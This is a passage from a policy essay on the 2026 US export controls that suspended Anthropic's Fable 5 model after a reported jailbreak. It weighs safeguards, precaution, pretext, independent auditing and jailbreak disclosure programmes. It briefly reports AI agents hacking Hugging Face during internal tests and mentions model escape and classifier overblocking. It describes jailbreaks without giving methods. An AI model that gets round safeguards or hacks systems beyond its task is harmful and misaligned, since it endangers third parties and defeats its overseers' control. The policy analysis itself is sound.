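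Moussouris also drew on earlier experience with export controls. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use technology, added "intrusion software" to their lists. Their wording was so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, and Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. Her example is a good reason to draft controls narrowly. It is weaker evidence of the harm done by an order that lasted 18 days, and the signatories did not estimate that harm.

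OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, later supported the broader claim that defenders are short of time. In an August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI and its co-signatories warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks became far more widespread. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models to defenders and benefit when customers share this urgency.

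Withdrawing a model with strong safeguards may also send its users to models with weaker ones. Luta Security's Moussouris wrote that other US models had fewer guardrails than Fable 5 and had, or would soon have, almost all of its capabilities. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), published by Immersive Labs, which sells cybersecurity training, makes a similar argument about open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. Neither source gives figures for where Fable 5's users went, and many could have switched to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. The argument is strongest for a long ban on a model whose closest substitutes have weak safeguards.

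### Who pays for safeguards

Strong safeguards take a lot of staff time and are unpopular. Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The classifiers interrupted just under 5 per cent of sessions, and the company admitted that its settings were "stricter than would be ideal". The open letter's signatories recalled that the guardrails had become a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". In its statement, Anthropic also listed its data retention rule among the drawbacks.

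Anthropic did not ask for a reward, but some observers worried about the lesson for other developers. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, argued that the government was slowing the most safety-focused developer while giving the others no clear guidance on what they could release. If a company invests heavily in safeguards and is still the first to lose its model, its rivals may decide that the investment is not worthwhile.

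Whether strong safeguards save a developer money depends on how much they reduce the chance of a recall. Suppose a recall would cost the developer $100 million and strong safeguards would cost $20 million. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Rule | Chance of recall with weak safeguards | Chance of recall with strong safeguards | Expected saving from strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
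| Recall after any jailbreak | 100% | 95% | $5 million |
| Recall after a serious jailbreak only | 60% | 10% | $50 million |
| Immunity for a model that passes a test at launch | 60% | 0% | $60 million |

A developer that considered only the cost of a recall would build the safeguards under the second rule but not under the first. Credit for strong safeguards is therefore enough to create the incentive, without immunity. Immunity would save the developer another $10 million, but it would also remove the threat of recall as a reason to keep the safeguards effective after launch. Real developers have other reasons to invest in safeguards, including the harm that misuse could do to people and to their own reputations.

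Events in June also gave developers a reason to block more. Anthropic got Fable 5 back after adding a classifier that interrupts programmers more often. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the reported behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened and that every US developer now faced pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails to avoid being singled out. She wanted developers to remove the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders.

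Moussouris therefore agreed with Anthropic that the order was wrong but objected to some of the safeguards the company cited in its defence. If governments gave credit only for resistance to jailbreaks, they would encourage the overblocking she described, so they would also need to consider how much legitimate work a safeguard stops.

The order may have weakened the incentive to look for jailbreaks more than the incentive to build safeguards. A reader commenting on *American government takes down Claude Fable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that developers would test less thoroughly, reasoning that you "can't report what you don't find". Both models were offline within days of Amazon's discovery, and a developer that feared the same outcome could give outside testers less time or access. Such behaviour would be hard to observe, but governments could reduce the risk by also giving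 developers credit for finding and disclosing jailbreaks.

### Credit without immunity

People who hold this view generally accept that governments may restrict AI models. According to SC Media, the open letter's signatories asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and for restrictions that went no further than public safety required. AI Village, a security group that helped draft the letter, affirmed in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that states have a right to regulate their companies. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

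Anthropic had taken this position before the order, in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published on 10 June (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's proposal of 2 June gives the outside evaluator no power to block a deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) proposes that independent evaluators review developers' own risk assessments. Under the proposal, if the assessment or the evaluation finds a significant risk of catastrophic harm "even taking active safeguards into account", a government agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Safeguards would therefore count in the estimate of risk, but a developer with good ones could still face restrictions if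 the remaining risk was too high.

Anthropic also writes that compliance with a federal scheme should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Because this concerns only state liability, it leaves open how far a good record should protect a developer from the federal agency.

Anthropic offers several options for preventing overreach by the agency, including a requirement that it seek its remedies in court. Another option would let the agency act only on specific failures, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of risk. The agency would then have no grounds to act against a developer that met its reporting duties and received a favourable finding from a qualified evaluator with enough time and access.

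Anthropic would benefit from rules that reward safeguards, since it claims to have the strongest. Techzine agreed with the company that the jailbreak was minor at most, but warned that letting Anthropic lay the groundwork for industry rules could entrench its position. Anthropic's framework would apply the same standards to all covered models of equivalent capability, which offers some protection against favouritism. However, developers that had already built extensive safeguards would find those standards easier to meet.

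The framework also leaves a gap for jailbreaks found between risk reports, as in the June dispute. Anthropic would require these reports every six months and an independent review of the latest one, but Amazon's researchers found their technique within days of the release. Developers would have 15 days to report a "Critical Safety Incident", which covers stolen model weights and actual harm but not a jailbreak that has yet to hurt anyone. Anthropic later promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, which partly fills this gap. But under the option that bars the agency from relying on its own assessment, officials who received a notice still could not restrict the model until the developer or an evaluator found a significant risk.

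## The case for letting government act whatever the test record

In June 2026 the government acted about a day after hearing of the Fable 5 jailbreak, without waiting for an evaluator to judge how serious it was. The argument for giving officials that freedom is that they have to protect the public from an attack, and they cannot learn from a model's good test results whether one is coming. No official has set out the full argument, but parts of it appear in a post by David Sacks, in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters and in unnamed officials' remarks to reporters.

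### Sacks's argument

Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). His X post of 13 June is the fullest public defence of the order. He based it on conversations with people inside and outside government, so parts of it are second-hand. The blogger thezvi reprinted the post in *American Government Takes Down Claude*, with a reply to each paragraph.

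Sacks began from the fact that Fable is Mythos with guardrails. If those fail, he wrote, "you've exposed Mythos and its advanced cyber capabilities to people who shouldn't have them". He added that Anthropic had promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation. The company did call its first Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for general release. The more dangerous a developer says its underlying model is, the more depends on the safeguards, and for a dangerous enough model even one failure in a thousand attempts may be too many.

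Sacks therefore held Anthropic responsible for fixing any vulnerability, "big or small". He found it "difficult to fathom" how anyone could call a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon operable "not serious".

In reply, thezvi pointed out that, by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from GPT-5.5, and that the government had left GPT-5.5 alone.

A defender of Sacks could answer that nobody had shown how well the technique would work on harder targets. According to Lawrence, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is true, the comparison with GPT-5.5 fails, but neither the companies nor the government has published evidence for it. Gold reports in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that Alex Stamos, who says he has seen the research, wrote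 that it contained valid findings but "no unique capabilities" that would justify such a reaction.

### What officials may know that testers do not

A test record covers only the attacks that testers have tried. Anthropic conceded in its 12 June statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Francesco Bailo of the University of Sydney argues in CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model* that people will get past guardrails and that governance should plan for the consequences. He also sees the administration's request for early access to models as an implicit admission that it does not trust companies to evaluate their own products fully.

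Officials may also know things that safeguard tests do not cover. A source told Albergotti (2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*) that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. About two weeks before the order, officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign entity's access to Mythos. The White House told Axios that the entity had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Tom's Hardware reports that in April outsiders had reached the restricted model using information from a data breach. Even a perfect result for Fable 5's classifiers would have been irrelevant to these worries, which were about who could use a different, less protected model.

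In his letter, Lutnick also raised the concern that foreign military intelligence users could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Officials sometimes have good reason to withhold the facts behind such fears, because disclosure can expose a source or warn a suspect. But in this case secrecy may have made the response less precise. Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If officials had named a suspect account, the company could have closed it and left everyone else's open.

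### Precaution and deference

The precautionary principle is a rule for decisions in which the possible harm is severe and the evidence incomplete. In the best-known version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Officials did not cite the principle in June, but their reasoning was similar. A government can restore access to a model, as Lutnick did on 30 June, but it cannot undo a successful attack on a country's banks. The threat of such an attack was largely why Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, according to Herrera and Nolan.

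Officials do not have to believe an attack is likely before they act. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a suspension costs $500 million and a major attack would cost $50 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. An official who had just heard an alarming report, and had no time to check it, might reasonably guess that a suspension would lower the chance by two points.

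The result of this calculation depends on how much the suspension reduces the chance of an attack. If nine in ten attackers would continue with another model, the reduction falls from two percentage points to 0.2, which is worth $100 million, and the suspension costs more than it saves. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is therefore relevant even to someone who fully accepts the precautionary argument.

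The argument is also strongest in the first few days, when a pause gives officials time to investigate. Gold reports that when President Trump was asked in an interview published on 19 June whether he saw Anthropic as a national security threat, he said, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." The controls on Fable 5 lasted another 11 days. Trump was talking about the company, not giving a technical assessment, but after a week of meetings officials could no longer say they had not had time to investigate the jailbreak.

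The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution gives no guidance when both acting and not acting carry risks. The security professionals who signed the June open letter similarly complained that the order took tools away from defenders. The government partly addressed this objection on 26 June, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

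US courts generally give officials considerable room in such decisions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and advice, even for peaceful purposes. It reasoned that when the government is trying to prevent harm, judges can give weight to its conclusions without requiring proof of every link in its case. Judges rarely have the expertise or the access to intelligence to second-guess a government's forecast of harm, and they do not answer to voters if it proves wrong.

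Officials given this deference must still follow a procedure. In June, Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, accepted that "national security demands such latitude" but objected to "the absence of any meaningful process", according to Gold. A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), after President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

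### The complaints about Anthropic's conduct

Officials complained about Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to share their strongest models for vetting, and Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, before the clearinghouse meant to handle the vetting existed. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the order. Several sources told Lawrence that the government had made clear Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

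They also thought Anthropic had dismissed the warning. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A similar source told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reachable that Friday. An official told Lawrence that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic said that there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

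Officials can reasonably consider a developer's conduct. Attackers keep looking for jailbreaks after a release, so the public's protection depends partly on how quickly the developer fixes each one. A company that dismisses the first warning may also be slow to act on the next, and testers cannot measure how quickly it will respond before launch.

The complaint about the clearinghouse is weaker. The executive order was voluntary and barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that Sacks himself had secured the language against licensing. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. Officials could reply that a voluntary system works only if developers respect its purpose, and that Anthropic, which had welcomed the order, could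 have held Fable 5 back until the clearinghouse was ready. That would be a fair reason to trust the company less, but not evidence that the model was dangerous.

### Whether the argument has a stopping point

If the government may act whatever the tests show, it could in principle act against any model. One official offered a limit of models at or above the level of Mythos, but that limit excludes fewer models as other developers catch up. Officials also tied the controls to hardening the government's own systems, but that work has no clear endpoint because organisations keep installing new software with new flaws.

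Sacks suggested a different limit when he wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible. As thezvi observed, Anthropic could easily block one particular technique. The eventual settlement suggests that officials would accept such a fix, together with promises of cooperation, without requiring perfect resistance.

Critics thought the order's practical effect would be much wider than either limit. One person familiar with the events told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. Reuters reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

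Supporters can point out that the government forced only one developer to withdraw its models and relented within three weeks. They could also accept a time limit without giving up their main argument. If officials may act early because they do not yet have the facts, an order could expire after a few weeks unless they can explain what they have learned since. The Straits Times reported that Lutnick's order instead applied "until further notice".

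### How to detect a pretext

An official could issue the same order, and cite the same secret evidence, out of either worry or vindictiveness. The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes vindictiveness hard to dismiss. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court, and had told all federal agencies to stop using its models.

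Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that some export restrictions on frontier models might be justified. But he said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether national security was the real motive. Sacks and a White House official both denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

Some of what officials and their associates said suggests other motives. Axios reports that the administration resented Anthropic's choice of an outside expert whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat", and one source said the solution might come down to an "attitude fix". Neither point concerns what an attacker could achieve with Fable 5. Officials may have been sincere in all the reasons they gave for the order, but the case for it is hard to disprove if they keep adding new ones.

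Other evidence suggests that the government's stated concern was not a pretext. The first warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little to gain from damaging it. The White House had led efforts to repair relations after the Pentagon dispute. The administration also asked for limits on GPT-5.6, even though it appeared to be on better terms with OpenAI. Herrera and Nolan report that Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in the week after the suspension.

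Outsiders' best check is probably to compare how the government treats developers whose models have similar capabilities and similar known weaknesses. The events of June don't allow a clean comparison, because officials considered GPT-5.5 less capable than Mythos, and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so the government could ask for a limited launch without recalling anything.

Courts can sometimes expose a pretext if they see the internal records. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match the department's stated reason. But a year earlier the court had upheld Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his hostile remarks about Muslims, because the order had a plausible security purpose. Judges who defer to officials on national security will struggle to detect when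 the stated reason is a pretext.

Officials could reply that congressional intelligence committees can examine classified evidence in private. That would allow some scrutiny without exposing sources, although the public would have to trust the committees' judgement.

### What the suspension cost

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that when access ended on 12 June, developers' automated work stopped partway through, and companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. That was an awkward result for an order meant partly to protect the United States against China. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors and technology executives warned the freeze was giving Chinese developers time to catch up. Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an "existential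 threat" to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The order also conflicted with the administration's own trade policy. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to sell American AI systems to allies as complete packages, with benefits that included faster export licence reviews (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Buyers have less reason to build on such a system if Washington can withdraw its model overnight. Four days after the order, Axios reported that some foreign governments had already begun to doubt that they could depend on American AI.

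A White House official told Axios that innovation was the administration's "number one priority" but that its "hands were tied". Supporters of the order can add that Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout and that the disruption was small compared with the damage from a major cyberattack. These accounts give no figure for the losses, so nobody can make that comparison with confidence.

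The government could restore access to the models much more easily than it could restore customers' confidence. Fortune (2026) argued after the controls ended that the damage "cannot be undone". If lost confidence raised the cost of the suspension in the earlier example from $500 million to $2 billion, the suspension would have to lower the chance of an attack by four percentage points to be worthwhile. A second suspension might cost even more, because foreign customers could no longer dismiss the first as an exception.

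## The case for giving evidence weight only when it is independently checked under published rules

In June 2026, Anthropic wanted officials to accept its account of a jailbreak and officials wanted the public to accept their account of a threat, but neither published enough for an outsider to check. A third view of the dispute is that a government should give weight to evidence about safeguards only when someone independent has verified it under rules published beforehand.

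Lawyers and policy analysts mostly ask for published rules, and safety researchers mostly ask for outside testing. Each condition achieves little without the other. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, but the government had published no rule about what result would keep the model on the market. Conversely, a developer that graded its own tests could satisfy almost any published rule.

Independent checking makes a good result more informative, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose developers report good results for 95 per cent of strong safeguards and 80 per cent of weak ones, because they choose which tests to run and report. An official who thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be strong or weak should raise the estimate that it is strong only to 54 per cent after a good report. If an independent evaluator passes 90 per cent of strong safeguards and 20 per cent of weak ones,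 a pass should raise the estimate to 82 per cent. The developer's report is still slightly informative, so giving it no weight is stricter than these figures justify. One reason to be strict anyway is that developers would have more reason to make their reports look good if those reports counted. This concern applies less to admissions of flaws, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product.

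The same standard applies to evidence against a developer. David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would both have needed checking before they counted. An independent evaluator could have settled much of the argument by running the missing trial of Amazon's technique on harder software.

### Publishing the rules first

Gold quotes Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who accepted that national security calls for latitude, as also warning that the administration would bring on the heavy regulation it feared. She wrote that in every earlier cycle she had documented, similar conduct had led to a catastrophe or an abuse, and then to strict rules. Demand for regulation did grow over the summer, but largely for another reason. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*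 (2026) links the new bills in Congress particularly to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, hacked the technology company Hugging Face.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits, outcomes that outsiders can understand and someone who answers for them, from a "reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy was writing about the vetting scheme in President Trump's June executive order, under which a group led by the National Security Agency can examine models for up to 30 days before release. She thinks such reviews are reasonable in principle but objects that the White House plans to keep their framework secret, so a developer cannot find out what it has to show.

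The legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic argument for this kind of complaint in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He argued that officials who keep their rules secret, apply them to past conduct or demand the impossible fail to make law at all, because nobody can follow such rules. Anthropic could fairly have objected on the first two grounds in June, since it learned what officials required only after it had released Fable 5. If officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, as press accounts said, Anthropic could have objected on the third ground too.

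Groups that rarely agree about regulation made similar criticisms of the order. Brad Carson, head of the pro-safety political group Public First, told Gold that the government's approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) was troubled that the public knew so few of the facts, and wanted Congress to pass a framework. In Lawfare, Rozenshtein also called on Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) favours quick executive measures first, then something that would bind the next administration, because a president can cancel executive measures as easily as make them.

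They agree much less about what the rules should require. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* praises standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because companies usually adopt them voluntarily. ARI (2026), a letter to senators from a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Publishing either set of rules would address the complaint about process, but only the second would force developers to let outsiders check their claims.

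### The November 2026 framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned paper from November 2026, comes close to the full position. It starts with a hazard scale for AI models that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires. The scale is based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

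Federal examiners would work inside companies developing the most advanced models, much as examiners do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to the companies' facilities and models, and would review safeguards while developers were still building a model. Their remit would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions.

The last part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to document risks, submit to independent testing before deployment and disclose known limitations. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented a system's safety could face civil liability and penalties.

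A published scale would have helped in June, because Anthropic and the government could have argued about which level Fable 5 belonged to and whether it had the matching safeguards. But the framework does not specify what a developer gains by meeting the requirements. It does not guarantee that a compliant model can stay on the market, provide a way to appeal or require the examiners' findings to be published. It also does not specify who could dismiss the examiners, although it describes them as independent. If they answered to the Commerce Secretary, they would be independent of Anthropic but not of the official who signed the June directive.

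Examiners inside a company could also see models that the public never uses. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it began during internal tests in which the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. A review limited to the finished product would not have covered those tests.

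### Who tests safeguards now

In a paper on how to audit frontier AI, Brundage et al. (2026) conclude that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. Several kinds of testers do examine safeguards, but the terms they work under differ greatly.

| Tester | Access | Who pays | What the tester may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Full, including versions without safeguards | The developer | What the developer approves |
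| Outside testers whom a developer invites | Set by agreement, sometimes before release | Often the developer | Set by agreement |
| Bounty hunters seeking jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The model in the programme, once the developer accepts the applicant | The developer, for successful reports | Nothing without the developer's consent |
| Participants in Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Fable 5 | Nobody | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
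| CAISI | Set by voluntary agreement, sometimes before release | US taxpayers | What the government approves; it has published no results for Fable 5 |
| UK AISI | Set by agreement with developers, sometimes before release | UK taxpayers | Its own reports, which do not always name the systems |
| Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress | The same as an ordinary user's, without telling the developer | US taxpayers | A public report with the companies' responses |
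| Independent researchers | The same as an ordinary user's | Themselves, employers or donors | Their findings, at some legal risk |

The testers with the most access to a model are generally the least free to publish their findings. Developers' staff can compare a model with and without its safeguards and see which classifier failed, while an outsider with an ordinary account sees only a refusal or an answer.

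Developers also employ most of the people who know how to do this work. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Academics often depend on companies for computing power, and Hatheway argues that this affects which questions they ask.

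Outside testers invited by the developer have better access but limited influence. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many developers' models before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe that experience as uneven, because developers listen but contest how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

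When a developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester has a reason to avoid displeasing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Safeguard tests are harder to repeat than chimney readings because the results depend on the tester's skill and persistence. A half-hearted test is therefore harder to detect, which strengthens the case for separating testers from the companies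 they test.

Public funding removes the commercial tie but can leave a political one. CAISI is part of the department that issued the June directive. A CAISI report would have embarrassed the department's secretary if it had found the original safeguards excellent, or if it had been harsh after he approved the model's return. CAISI's access also depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its methods could withdraw.

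UK AISI has no part in US export decisions. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not seek to mandate requirements and wants to help the industry develop good practice. Developers may share more with a body that cannot punish them, but AISI also depends on their cooperation. When it leaves systems unnamed, as in parts of its trends report, an official cannot use the results for or against a particular company.

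At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office sent undercover investigators to test the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It needed no developer's permission, and because it works for Congress, it is also independent of the administration. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the investigators ran tests in the spring of 2026, but the report did not come out until November. By then a developer could reply that it had changed the safeguards. Such an audit is useful for checking a developer's general record, but too slow for a decision about a model released last week.

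### Flaws that never reach the record

A developer's record contains only the jailbreaks that someone managed to report. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work by several disciplines and that its product's own feedback tools suit them better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither tool let them describe a technique rather than a single bad answer, and neither promised a response. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence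 that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay people for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before taking part. Anthropic requires participants to get its express consent before disclosing any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, and OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". It is unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

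Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a technique published before the developer has fixed it. In cybersecurity, the older practice was an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could still privately tell other affected companies. A permanent secrecy agreement long outlasts the danger and prevents officials from learning how often a developer's safeguards fail. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement for the privilege of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. Some skilled testers apparently refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought that a secrecy agreement was "a lot to ask".

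Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can manage with less secrecy. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once the timing is settled and tell other developers. Anthropic set up the programme after the June suspension, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its greater openness more to outside pressure than to any difference in risk. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm.

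Developers then grade the reports they receive, often by criteria that they do not publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Two companies may also grade the same jailbreak very differently. The industry has begun work on a shared severity scale, but its makers advised against relying on the draft before the comment period ended. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, in Tom's Hardware, reports this advice and gives the end of the comment period as 21 December 2026.

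Fear of liability may keep other flaws out of the record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that when a company documents a risk, it creates evidence that people harmed by its product could later use to show negligence. Leaving a report unanswered may therefore be legally safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no case in which a developer ignored a jailbreak for this reason, but they do show that developers care about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic had lobbied against the bill.

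Researchers also have legal concerns. Trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks most developers' terms of use, and legal protection for good-faith security research may not apply when a company excludes jailbreaks from its programme.

Officials who simply counted known jailbreaks would therefore reward developers that ignore reports, because those that invite, answer and record them will have longer lists. The November framework's penalties for concealment would counter this incentive, but they apply only to defence work.

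### Testers with a stake in the result

Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it stood to lose from the suspension of Fable 5, but it also competes with Anthropic. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists Amazon among the developers with their own frontier safety policy. After the dispute, Amazon helped Anthropic and others draft a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so a company that reports such flaws helped decide how their severity is rated.

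These interests do not show that Amazon's finding was wrong. Anyone with its prompts and access to the model could repeat the work, and Anthropic largely accepted the results while disputing their importance. The conflict of interest matters more for what nobody else could check, such as how Andy Jassy described the finding to Scott Bessent. If Amazon had sent its report to a neutral evaluator first, officials could have relied less on his description.

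People who call for more outside testing can also have a stake in it. FAR.AI signed the coalition's letter to the Senate, and compulsory audits would probably bring it more work. Its account of how developers respond to findings is still useful evidence, because it has tested models for many of them. But the public should know a tester's interests as well as its results, whether the tester is a large investor or a small non-profit.

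### Whether a formal process could act in time

If unverified evidence counted for nothing, officials who thought a cyberattack might be days away would have to ignore a credible company's warning until an evaluator had repeated its work. Few governments would accept that, so a sensible version of this view has to allow some action on incomplete evidence.

A US federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but an order granted that way normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Officials could suspend a model under a similar rule, provided they gave their reasons immediately and had an independent evaluator test the claim before the suspension expired. The June controls had no deadlines and lasted 18 days, so a formal process with a two-week limit might well have been faster.

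Bills before Congress would handle emergencies differently. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A judge could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

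Judging by the public evidence, Amazon's finding would have fallen far short of that test. Supporters of the June directive could object that such a law would allow quick action but that the government could almost never use it. They would then be disagreeing with Anthropic about how much risk the public should bear, and a legislature is better placed to decide that than an official with a 90-minute deadline.

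Slow rule-making is a harder problem. The November framework allows six months for writing the hazard scale, and a new model could make some of the levels obsolete before the agencies publish them. De Mooy suggests borrowing from hardware export controls, where officials publish a measurable threshold, such as processor speed, and revise it as technology improves. A measure of hacking skill would be harder to define, but regulators could update a single threshold more quickly than a whole set of rules.

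### Who would write the rules

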